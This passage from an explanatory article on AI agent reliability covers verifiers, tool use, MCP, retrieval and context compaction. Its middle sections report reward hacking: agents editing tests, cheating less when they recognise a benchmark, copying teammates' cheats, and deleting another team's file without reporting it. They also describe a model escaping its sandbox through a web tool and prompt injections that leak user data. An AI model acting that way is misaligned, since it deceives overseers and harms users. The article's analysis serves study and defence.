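The 36% figure also applies only if mistakes are never fixed. Coding agents often notice and fix their own mistakes when a program crashes or a test fails. An agent that repairs 80% of its errors in this way would complete 82% of the 20-step tasks without a separate verifier. The calculation therefore underestimates reliability on tasks where mistakes become visible during the work. It is more accurate when a wrong figure goes into a report and nothing later contradicts it.

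Some mistakes cannot be undone. If one of the 20 steps is a payment, and the verifier sees it only after the money has gone, the overall success rate falls only from 86% to 83%, but a company that runs the task 100 times should expect about five wrong payments. Of 3,607 incidents with agents in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an automatic classifier labelled 17.2% as destructive actions and rated 3.4% as irreversible or critical harm. These are unverified reports from users, who are more likely to post about damage than about uneventful use, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents do such damage.

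### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton University, took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people. They divide it into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics:

- *Consistency* is how far repeated runs agree in their outcome, their actions and their cost. The outcome score for each task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed.
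- *Robustness* is accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The disturbances are failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- *Predictability* is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Discrimination, a separate metric, is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.
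- *Safety* is 1 minus the probability that the agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity of a violation.

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers exclude safety because an average would hide the harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding and combining information from the web. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 that other researchers had found to contain errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's randomness setting at zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made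 tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved before, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well but were still sensitive, to varying degrees, to changes in wording. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Discrimination matters for any system that passes doubtful cases to a person, because if an agent is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, its confidence can't be used to decide which to pass on.

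Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would be reliable without separate work, but point out that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. Their outcome score complicates the comparison with accuracy because it can fall as a model improves. If a model goes from solving a task 10% of the time to solving it 50% of the time, its consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0. If it then reaches 90%, the score returns to 0.64. Some of the flat trend may therefore come from tasks that models have started to solve but haven't mastered. Those models are still hard to predict, but the trend would then be weaker evidence that reliability will keep lagging.

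The study also used only one harness for each benchmark, and the researchers warn that another could produce a qualitatively different profile. Newer models added little reliability in those two harnesses, but the results don't show how much a harness with a good verifier would have added. How much reliability a user needs also depends on how the agent is used. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but Rabanser and colleagues consider the same agent unacceptable if it works alone.

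### Agents that cheat the verifier

The calculations above treat the verifier's miss rate as fixed, but an agent can raise it by *reward hacking*, which means passing the check without doing the work, for instance by editing the tests. This is worse than an ordinary error because the system records the failure as a success.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The figure for each of 20 models is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8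 Flash. In one example from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent told to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. Faisal also gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little.

Neither the tracker's overview nor these two news reports state whether every model ran in the same harness. If the harnesses differed, they account for some of the range. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is probably too large for the harness alone to explain, but other experiments show that a model's surroundings can change its rate a great deal. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut the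 cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. Thaman also found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

Results also depend on how a task is worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability", with a chess program available. Astra used the program in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, Astra did not use the program in any of five runs, and lost. Some of what looks like cheating may therefore be a defensible reading of a vague instruction, although the failure to disclose the program is harder to excuse.

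In another small experiment, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) added one sentence telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's hardly changed. On a broader set of environments, peralice measured rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. The two models had tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. peralice calls the work very tentative, but if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a low measured rate may not carry over to ordinary use.

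The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much narrower range of cheating rates in its cybersecurity tests, from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 over 475 runs per model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor check, since AISI found that models did not consistently admit it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. A separate model that reads the agent's work does better, at least in clear cases. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found such a judge highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating on programming problems, and that extra tests hidden from the agent added little.

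### Whether more agents can buy reliability

swyx (2026), in *The Case for AI Systems Engineering*, an essay in Latent Space, sorts the reasons why people cannot use AI for a task into four limits: the model's intelligence, the cost, missing context, and too little computing capacity for all the work. swyx considered adding unreliability and decided that it reduces to cost. One can "often" put more agents on a problem, and later use evaluation and further training to make the solution cheaper.

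With a perfect verifier, the system succeeds as soon as one attempt does, so pass@k is the right measure of its reliability. To reach 99.9%, it needs 5 independent attempts if each succeeds 80% of the time, 10 if each succeeds 50% of the time, and 66 if each succeeds 10% of the time. The Lean proof checker is nearly a perfect verifier, which helps explain why a model that usually fails can still be worth running on a hard theorem.

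With an imperfect verifier, the argument weakens as the task gets harder. If 10% of attempts at a task are right, and the verifier catches 90% of errors and never rejects correct work, then of every 100 attempts it accepts the 10 that are right and 9 that are wrong. A system that keeps trying until something passes will deliver a wrong answer 47% of the time, and allowing more attempts won't change that. Thaman's finding about harder tasks adds to the problem, because agents may cheat more when correct attempts are rare.

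Where no verifier exists, agents can vote. If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 94% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single agent. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If all the agents make the same mistake on 10% of questions, voting cannot raise the system's accuracy above 90%.

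Agents that can see each other's work are even less independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Keeping agents apart would stop them copying one another, but it would also stop them building on each other's good work, and it would not remove any faults they share from training.

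swyx could reply that a mistake every agent makes is a limit of intelligence or context, which the essay lists separately. That is a fair classification, but it doesn't help the person who has to decide whether to trust the answer. Ten agents that agree because they are right look the same as ten that agree because they share a misunderstanding. More spending can tell them apart only if it buys new information, such as a better test or the opinion of someone who knows the subject.

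Extra agents can also increase risk when their actions are irreversible. If each of ten agents has an independent 1% chance of deleting a live database, the chance that at least one does so is 9.6%. A harness can avoid this by giving each agent its own copy of the database and applying only a result that passes a check, so the remaining problem is the cost of running the extra agents. However, a harness can't discard a bank transfer that has already been sent.

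## Tools: search, code and checkers that a model can call

A model without tools can use only its training and its context, and running it again adds nothing to either. Tools such as web search, a calculator, a database or a test suite can supply facts the model lacks, compute exactly what it would otherwise estimate, and check whether its answer is right. Of these uses, checking usually improves reliability the most.

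### How a tool call works

Suppose someone asks an agent how many open issues (bug reports and requests) in a software project mention security. The harness first lists the available tools in the context, describing each with a sentence or two about its purpose and a schema, the formal list of arguments it accepts. If two tools have nearly the same description, the model has little basis for choosing between them. Descriptions also take up space in every call to the model. Fifty descriptions of 200 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) add 10,000 tokens per call.

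The model then writes a structured request, usually in JSON, a common text format for data. The core of a request to a search tool might be `{"name": "search", "arguments": {"q": "security"}}`. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the harness has to sort whatever the model writes into a final answer, a tool call or a malformed string. If the request is well formed, the harness can check it against the schema and the agent's permissions before running the program. The program is ordinary software, so it can multiply two long numbers without a mistake. Its result goes back into the context, often shortened. Any error message goes back too, and the model has to work out from the wording what went wrong.

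### The Model Context Protocol

If ten AI applications each need a separate connector to each of twenty services, developers have to write 200 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 30. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is the most common protocol of this kind. It began as a practical way to connect AI applications to tools, data and services, according to *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) by the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation.

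A service offers its tools through a program called an MCP server, and the harness contains a matching client. The client gets a list of tools from the server, and the harness copies their descriptions into the model's context. When the model calls a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed the sessions that servers had to maintain (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries everything needed to answer it, so any copy of a server can respond. If a tool needs to keep track of something between calls, such as a half-filled shopping basket, it can return an identifier that the model includes in its next request. The developers found that this worked better than hidden session memory, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool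 to another.

A server can also interrupt a call to request a missing detail or a confirmation. The client gets the answer and resends the original request with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to request confirmation of a new project's cost or of a query that would delete data. The server's code triggers the confirmation, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the model to request it, but the harness still has to show the question to a person.

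The MCP project reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software packages. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Honeycomb, a software monitoring company, has given a more direct sign of use. It said that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

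### How models learned to call tools

The first agents learned about tools from a few examples in the prompt. Toolformer, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2023, instead trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. The researchers first had the model insert possible calls into ordinary text. They ran each call and kept it if

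L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ is the model's loss on the words that follow when it can see the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of its losses with no call and with the call but no result, and τ is a threshold. In the sentence "Of 250 voters, 85, or 34%, stayed at home", a calculator call for 85/250 just before "34%" makes the next words much easier to predict, so the call would probably be kept. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the kept calls included. The trained model beat GPT-3, which is about 26 times its size, on arithmetic word problems.

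Toolformer could not learn to feed one tool's result into another, because the researchers had generated each call in its training data separately. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on whole tasks, which can reward a long sequence of calls when the task succeeds.

### The same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, and the questions are hard even for specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives scores for three Anthropic models with and without web search and code execution. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, collected the figures for the other three models below from the companies' own documents. The last column is the gain from tools divided by the model's error rate without them.

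| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

Every model scored higher with tools, and Opus 5 with tools outscored the newer Fable 5.1 without them. Stronger models gained less, and the two strongest gained less even as a share of the errors they made without tools. They may already store more of what a search would find. But the exam excludes questions that a quick internet search would answer, so these scores understate the value of search for ordinary questions about recent events or a company's own records.

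Gains were far larger where a tool could measure or check something. Chartography has 100 tasks that involve reading specialised charts, such as contour maps. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% by looking at the image and 86.2% when it could also crop the image and analyse it with code. In BenchCAD, a model sees pictures of a machine part and writes a program that reproduces its shape. The score is the volume that the two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together. Fable 5.1 scored 0.437 without tools and 0.843 with them. Anthropic links this gain to the model being able to look at its intermediate results and correct them.

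Tools made almost no difference to Fable 5.1's score on GDP.pdf, which tests the reading of long professional documents (85.4% without tools, 85.1% with them). The documents were already in the model's input, and it evidently did not need tools to read them.

A better model can also achieve much of a tool's benefit without using the tool. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on Chartography without tools. That closes about 70% of the gap between Fable 5.1's scores without and with tools.

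### Why a checker does more than extra information

Information makes each attempt more likely to be right, while a checker controls which attempts leave the system. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time. Good documentation might halve its errors, which would raise that to 80%. Now suppose that the model gets no documentation, but a test catches 90% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. Of 100 attempts, the test accepts the 60 right ones and 4 wrong ones, so 94% of accepted answers are right. If p is the model's success rate and c is the share of errors that the test catches, the share of accepted answers that are right is

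p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

The test multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1/(1 − c), which is ten in this example. With both the documentation and the test, 98% of accepted answers are right. The drawback of the test is that the system discards some attempts and sometimes delivers nothing, but a reported failure is usually easier to deal with than a wrong answer that looks right.

Lean is close to a perfect verifier because a small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check.

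Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as written. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 when the numbers are natural numbers, and any number divided by zero is also 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different from what its author intended, and Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Someone has to check the statement and its definitions, though this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

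Most software has no complete specification, and a test suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, and found that the hidden tests, which were written for a reference solution, had rejected some solutions that were at least as good. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy it can run, without seeing the source code. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 90% on the hidden tests.

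Such tests waste attempts by rejecting good work. Tests that accept bad work do more damage, because they allow reward hacking. Access to a tool can also make a test easier to cheat on. When Anthropic ran Humanity's Last Exam with web search, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the records for answers taken from such sources, which were then marked wrong.

### Fewer tools or better ones

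Vercel, a company that hosts websites, rebuilt an internal agent that answers employees' questions by writing database queries. The old version had separate tools for tasks such as searching the data catalogue, finding how tables connect and checking a query's syntax. The new version had two tools, one for running shell commands, which can search and read files, and one for running database queries. Both versions used Claude Opus 4.5. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* reports that the success rate rose from 80% to 100% and the average time fell from 275 seconds to 77.

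Zhang and colleagues cite this as a cut from 15 tools to 2, although the code in Vercel's post lists 17 in the old version. The size of the test is a bigger problem. It had only five queries, so the improvement was from four right answers to five. An agent that still succeeded 80% of the time would get all five right in about a third of such tests. The reduction in time is better evidence, but Vercel's figures are not quite consistent. Vercel describes a run of the old agent that failed after 100 steps, yet gives that agent's average as about 12 steps, which is impossible if that run was one of the five.

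Vercel adds that the change worked only because its data files were well organised and clearly documented. Its new agent also kept the database tool, so the result doesn't show that a shell alone is enough.

Goyal (2026), in *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, compared the options more directly, using questions about issues and proposed code changes on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An agent that could query a database answered every question correctly, in 45 seconds on average. An agent with only a shell scored 52.7% and took 401 seconds, and one with simple tools for searching and reading files scored 63.0%. Part of the gap came from faults in the test. Shell commands were timing out because one operation examined 68,000 files, and five of the expected answers were wrong. Fixing these faults narrowed the gap considerably. An agent with both a shell and a database then scored 100% consistently,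 because it checked its query results against the files, though it used about twice as many tokens as the database-only agent.

The most systematic evidence comes from a September 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, who added components to Mini-SWE-agent one at a time. They tested each version on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with two Chinese models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With only Mini-SWE-agent's shell, the models scored 42.88 and 45.14. Adding tools for reading a file, writing one, editing part of one and finding files by name raised those scores by 4.57 and 3.54 points. The shell could already do all four things, so the tools helped by giving the models a better way to make requests.

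More tool calls did not always improve results. Helper agents with task-specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised scores by 5.91 and 4.46 points, while general helpers for stages such as design and testing lowered them. With DeepSeek, the general helpers led to slightly more tool calls per task than the specific ones (332 against 315) but lower scores. Condensing the context also lowered scores, by 4.86 and 3.85 points. Switching on every component, including those that lowered scores, produced gains of 7.37 and 6.21 points and brought the small harness within about two points of Claude Code.

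In one task, the plain shell agent ran the original program 133 times to see how it behaved, and its own version then passed 25% of the tests. The agent with the full harness ran it 43 times, and its version passed 68%. Hu and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences in their study are uncertain. But the file tools and the specific helpers improved both models' scores.

Together, the three tests favour giving a model a shell for exploring and a dedicated tool for any operation with an exact form, such as a database query or a file edit. The tools most worth removing are probably those that make decisions the model can make itself, as many of Vercel's did.

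### Wrong calls and misread results

A tool helps an agent only if the agent calls it. The Biggish's *Vercel research* describes another test by Vercel, on questions about recent software documentation. Agents that had to look up the documentation passed 53% of the time, because they often failed to call the tool or used it incorrectly. They passed every time when the relevant text was already in their context. This account is second-hand, but the failure is plausible, because a model that learned an outdated command in training may use it without looking up the new one.

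Tool results can also mislead a model. If a search for issues that mention security times out and returns an empty list, the model may report that there are none. The harness can easily prevent this by returning a message that the search stopped after ten seconds and is incomplete.

Combined tools can also do more than their designers expected. During internal tests, Anthropic found that a model with a tool for opening any web address could use public websites to run code outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Anthropic then limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results.

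### Hostile instructions in fetched content

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool's description. The user's request and the attacker's text reach the model in the same context, and nothing in the model strictly separates instructions from data. An agent asked to summarise a page may therefore follow a hidden line telling it to send the user's files somewhere. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. The danger has grown as agents have gained tools that let them take actions.

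VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that, by Anthropic's account, persistent attackers got past the defences of Claude Opus 4.6 more than half the time in one setting. Weeks earlier, the security company PromptArmor had shown that hidden instructions could make Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, leak private data through an address that the product's network restrictions allowed. Willison thought it unfair to tell non-programmers to watch for suspicious behaviour.

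Later models resist such attacks much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers who could try 15 times succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against Opus 4.8 in 5.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes, but also that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

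With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks. Real attackers also choose the attacks that work and can put the same text on thousands of pages. As The Decoder notes, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

The harness can limit the damage when an attack succeeds. It can block an agent that reads untrusted pages from opening private files, and block one that handles private files from sending data out. It can also require a person's approval before a payment or a deletion. These restrictions do not depend on the model recognising an attack, but they make the agent less useful, because many of the jobs people want to hand over, such as answering email, combine private data, untrusted text and sending messages.

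## Retrieval and the management of context

Giving a model the right text is easy when there is only one short document. With a 400-page staff handbook or a large program, the harness has to select which parts to include, and a poor selection can ruin the answer. The standard method is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search program finds passages relevant to a question and the model answers from them.

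### From document to cited answer

Suppose a handbook gives employees 18 weeks of parental leave and adds, two paragraphs later, that "staff appointed for a limited period receive 12 weeks". An employee asks, "I'm on a fixed-term contract. How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" The right answer is 12, and a RAG system can fail to give it because of an error at any of five stages.

The system first splits the handbook into chunks, often of a few hundred words. If a split falls just before the exception, the heading "Parental leave" is in the previous chunk, and nothing in the new chunk indicates what the 12 weeks are for.

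It then indexes the chunks. A keyword index records which words occur in which chunks. A common scoring formula, BM25, favours chunks that use the question's words often and gives more weight to rare words. This works well for exact names and numbers, but "fixed-term" does not match "appointed for a limited period". A vector index copes better with paraphrase. An *embedding model* turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system does the same with the question q and looks for chunks d with a high cosine similarity:

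cos(q, d) = q · d / (|q| |d|)

A chunk similar to the query may still be the wrong one. For example, a passage about sick leave for fixed-term staff could score higher than the exception. GitHub reported a case in which its Copilot assistant's top result for a function called findOne was the code of a different function, find.

To rank the chunks, many systems then merge the two indexes' results by *reciprocal rank fusion*, which scores each chunk by adding up 1/(60 + r) for each list it appears in, where r is its place in that list. If the exception comes first in the vector list but is missing from the keyword list, it scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A chunk in 20th place on both lists scores 2/80, or 0.025, and overtakes it. If the system keeps five chunks and five others overtake the exception this way, the exception never reaches the model. A *reranker*, a slower model that processes the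 question together with each candidate, can correct the order, but only among the candidates it receives.

The system inserts the remaining chunks into the context, each with a label such as a page number. If it shortens them to save space, it may cut the sentence that matters. Finally, the model writes an answer with citations. Even with both paragraphs in the context, it can overlook the exception, answer "18 weeks" and cite a real page number. None of these failures produces an error message.

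### Searching again instead of once

If the system searches only once, the model cannot recover what the search missed. An agent can read the first results, notice that the handbook uses the phrase "staff appointed for a limited period", and search again with those words. It can also open the whole chapter to restore the context lost when the text was split. This requires more calls to the model, more tokens and a longer wait.

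Coding agents have gone furthest in letting the model do its own searching. According to *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), most commercial ones start with grep, an old program that finds exact text in files, then read the matching code and refine the search. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in a May 2025 interview with Latent Space (*Claude Code*) that early versions used a vector index, but letting the model search the files worked much better. Cherny admitted that the evidence was "mostly vibes" with some internal benchmarks. An index also falls out of date as programmers change the code, Cherny said, and a company has to store it securely because it is a sensitive copy of the code.

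Grep suits code because programmers refer to a function by its exact name everywhere. But it treats a program as plain text, so the agent has to work out which functions call which others.

The company behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, defended vector search longer than most. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain, November 2025) reported that agents with both grep and vector search answered questions about code 12.5% more accurately on average than agents with grep alone. The effect was much smaller in a live test, where users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code, or 2.6% more in projects with at least 1,000 files. The company had an interest in the result because it had trained its own embedding model. According to a later reply in its forum thread *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, the agent now relied mainly on grep and reading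 files, especially with newer models tuned for that kind of search. This suggests that training models to search has partly replaced the vector index.

Independent comparisons do not settle which method is better. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 720 questions about 15 Python projects. The agents answered 65.2% correctly with a vector index and 46.2% with a planner that sent a helper agent to search the files and report back. Each correct answer from the planner design also cost more than twice as much. Much of the gap in accuracy comes from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, without which the averages are 57% and 48%. The researchers traced 41.8% of the planner design's failures to the hand-off between planner and helper, which usually led to a confident wrong answer. They did not test an agent that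 searches the files itself, so the study is better evidence against delegating the search than against grep.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories, using ten combinations of model and harness. When search results went straight into the context, grep beat vector search in all ten. When the harness saved the results to a file for the model to open, vector search won in half the combinations, and GPT-5.4's score with grep in Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%.

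However, a second experiment included what appears to be the same condition, and the results differ widely. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% with grep in the first experiment and 94.0% in the second. In the researchers' own harness, Opus did better with grep in the first experiment and with vector search in the second. That harness also began each run with 15 passages from a vector search, so its grep results did not come from grep alone. With this much unexplained variation, grep's wins in every comparison in the first experiment are weak evidence that it is better in general.

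Training a model to search may matter more than the choice of index. *CodeGrep* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to find the code relevant to a bug. The agent retrieved well in 43.0% of cases, compared with 7.0% each for BM25 and an off-the-shelf vector model.

### Found, supported and correct

Finding the right source, citing a source that supports the answer, and giving a correct answer are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Even after the search has found the exception, the assistant can correctly tell the employee "12 weeks" but link to the general rule, which does not support that answer. It can also say "18 weeks" with the same link, which supports the figure even though it is wrong for this employee.

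Repeated search helps agents find the documents they need. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) tested an agent on 830 hard research questions for which the necessary documents were known. The agent had collected 78.15% of those documents after its first search and 94.65% by the end. But the short previews it saw covered only 73.87% of them, so some necessary documents were in its workspace but never appeared in a preview.

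Researchers have tested whether sources support AI answers for longer in law than in any other field. In 2024, Stanford researchers found that retrieval-based research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of responses. They counted any answer that misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes these errors more narrowly, as fabricated citations. The difference matters because a lawyer can spot an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real one to find that it does not support the point.

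Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, combined two search methods with four models and asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and a national civil code. They split the answers into single claims and checked each one. The share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim ranged from 8.3% (GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code) to 48.3% (a small Llama model with vector search on the GDPR).

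Longer answers are more likely to contain a hallucination, even when the rate per claim is low. On the GDPR, GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated 1.5% of its claims, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. Its answers averaged about 18 claims. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being hallucinated, about 24% of answers that long would contain at least one.

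Das and colleagues also distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. With vector search on the GDPR, 36.2% of GPT-5's answers contained a hallucinated claim of either sort, but only 5.3% contained a contradicted one. Many of the unsupported claims may have been true. This breakdown is only a rough guide. In 5 of the 16 combinations of system and law, the rate for contradicted claims is higher than the rate for both sorts together, which would be impossible if both rates came from the same judgments.

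Some questions contain a mistake that a search cannot easily expose. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. A search returns passages about assessments and transparency but none saying that the registry doesn't exist, and many systems based their answers on the false assumption. On a separate set of questions written by a legal expert, GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated in 31% of its answers to GDPR questions with false assumptions, about twice its rate on the others.

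The choice of questions also had a large effect. The system with the lowest hallucination rate on the civil code, 8.3%, hallucinated in 33.8% of its answers to the expert's questions about the same code. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* adds that measured rates depend on how complete the checker's database is, since a real citation missing from it looks invented. The four models that Das and colleagues tested are also much weaker than those of late 2026. The group's results, like Stanford's, are good evidence that retrieval does not remove hallucination, but poor estimates of how often a current product hallucinates.

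Tests of correctness can penalise a system for keeping to its sources. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, gave small models the manuals for factory machines and asked about safety. Some systems correctly replied that the manuals did not contain the answer, but the grader marked them wrong because the reference answer drew on information from elsewhere. That reply is much better than a guess for a worker about to reach into a machine.

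### Summaries, notes and memory

An agent that works for hours eventually produces more commands, results and drafts than fit in the *context window*, the maximum amount of text that a model accepts at once, so only some of them can be kept there. Accuracy can fall well before the window is full, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls "context rot". In a 2025 test quoted on Hacker News, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and 10 of 12 models lost more than half of their short-input score. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) measured a drop of 14 percentage points when the relevant item was in the middle of 500,000 tokens.

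Irrelevant text does less harm if the agent searches the material instead of reading all of it. In their second experiment, Sen and colleagues increased the number of past conversations from 5 to between 39 and 66, nearly all of them irrelevant to the question, and average accuracy barely changed.

The usual remedy is *compaction*, which means summarising long sessions, as Codex and Claude Code both do. In the version that *CompactionRL* (2026) describes, the model continues from the summary and the most recent turns. Anthropic says that Claude Code's summary preserves design decisions and unresolved bugs, and that the agent also receives the five files it used most recently. A gentler variant deletes only the results of old tool calls.

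No summary can be sure to keep what the agent will need later. *KVMem* (2026) gives the argument. A summary is shorter than the history, so two different histories, H₁ and H₂, can have the same summary:

C(H₁) = C(H₂)

When a system replaces its history with a summary of limited size, two different histories can end up with the same summary. A later question that depends on the difference between them cannot be answered from the summary. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives coin tosses as an example. A 1,000-bit summary can distinguish 2¹⁰⁰⁰ histories, but 1,001 tosses have twice as many possible outcomes, so some outcomes must share a summary.

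Few jobs resemble a list of coin tosses, so in practice it matters which details disappear. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), exact numbers, exceptions and edge cases are lost first, so a summary of the handbook would probably keep the 18 weeks and drop the 12.

Compaction can also remove instructions. Cat Wu, who worked on Claude Code with Cherny, said in the same 2025 interview that the model could lose part of the original request after several compactions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) later measured this with four leading models on long research and programming tasks. On average, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. If a missing rule is "never touch the live database", the agent may finish its task and still do serious damage. A harness can avoid this by keeping such rules outside the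 history and reinserting them after every compaction.

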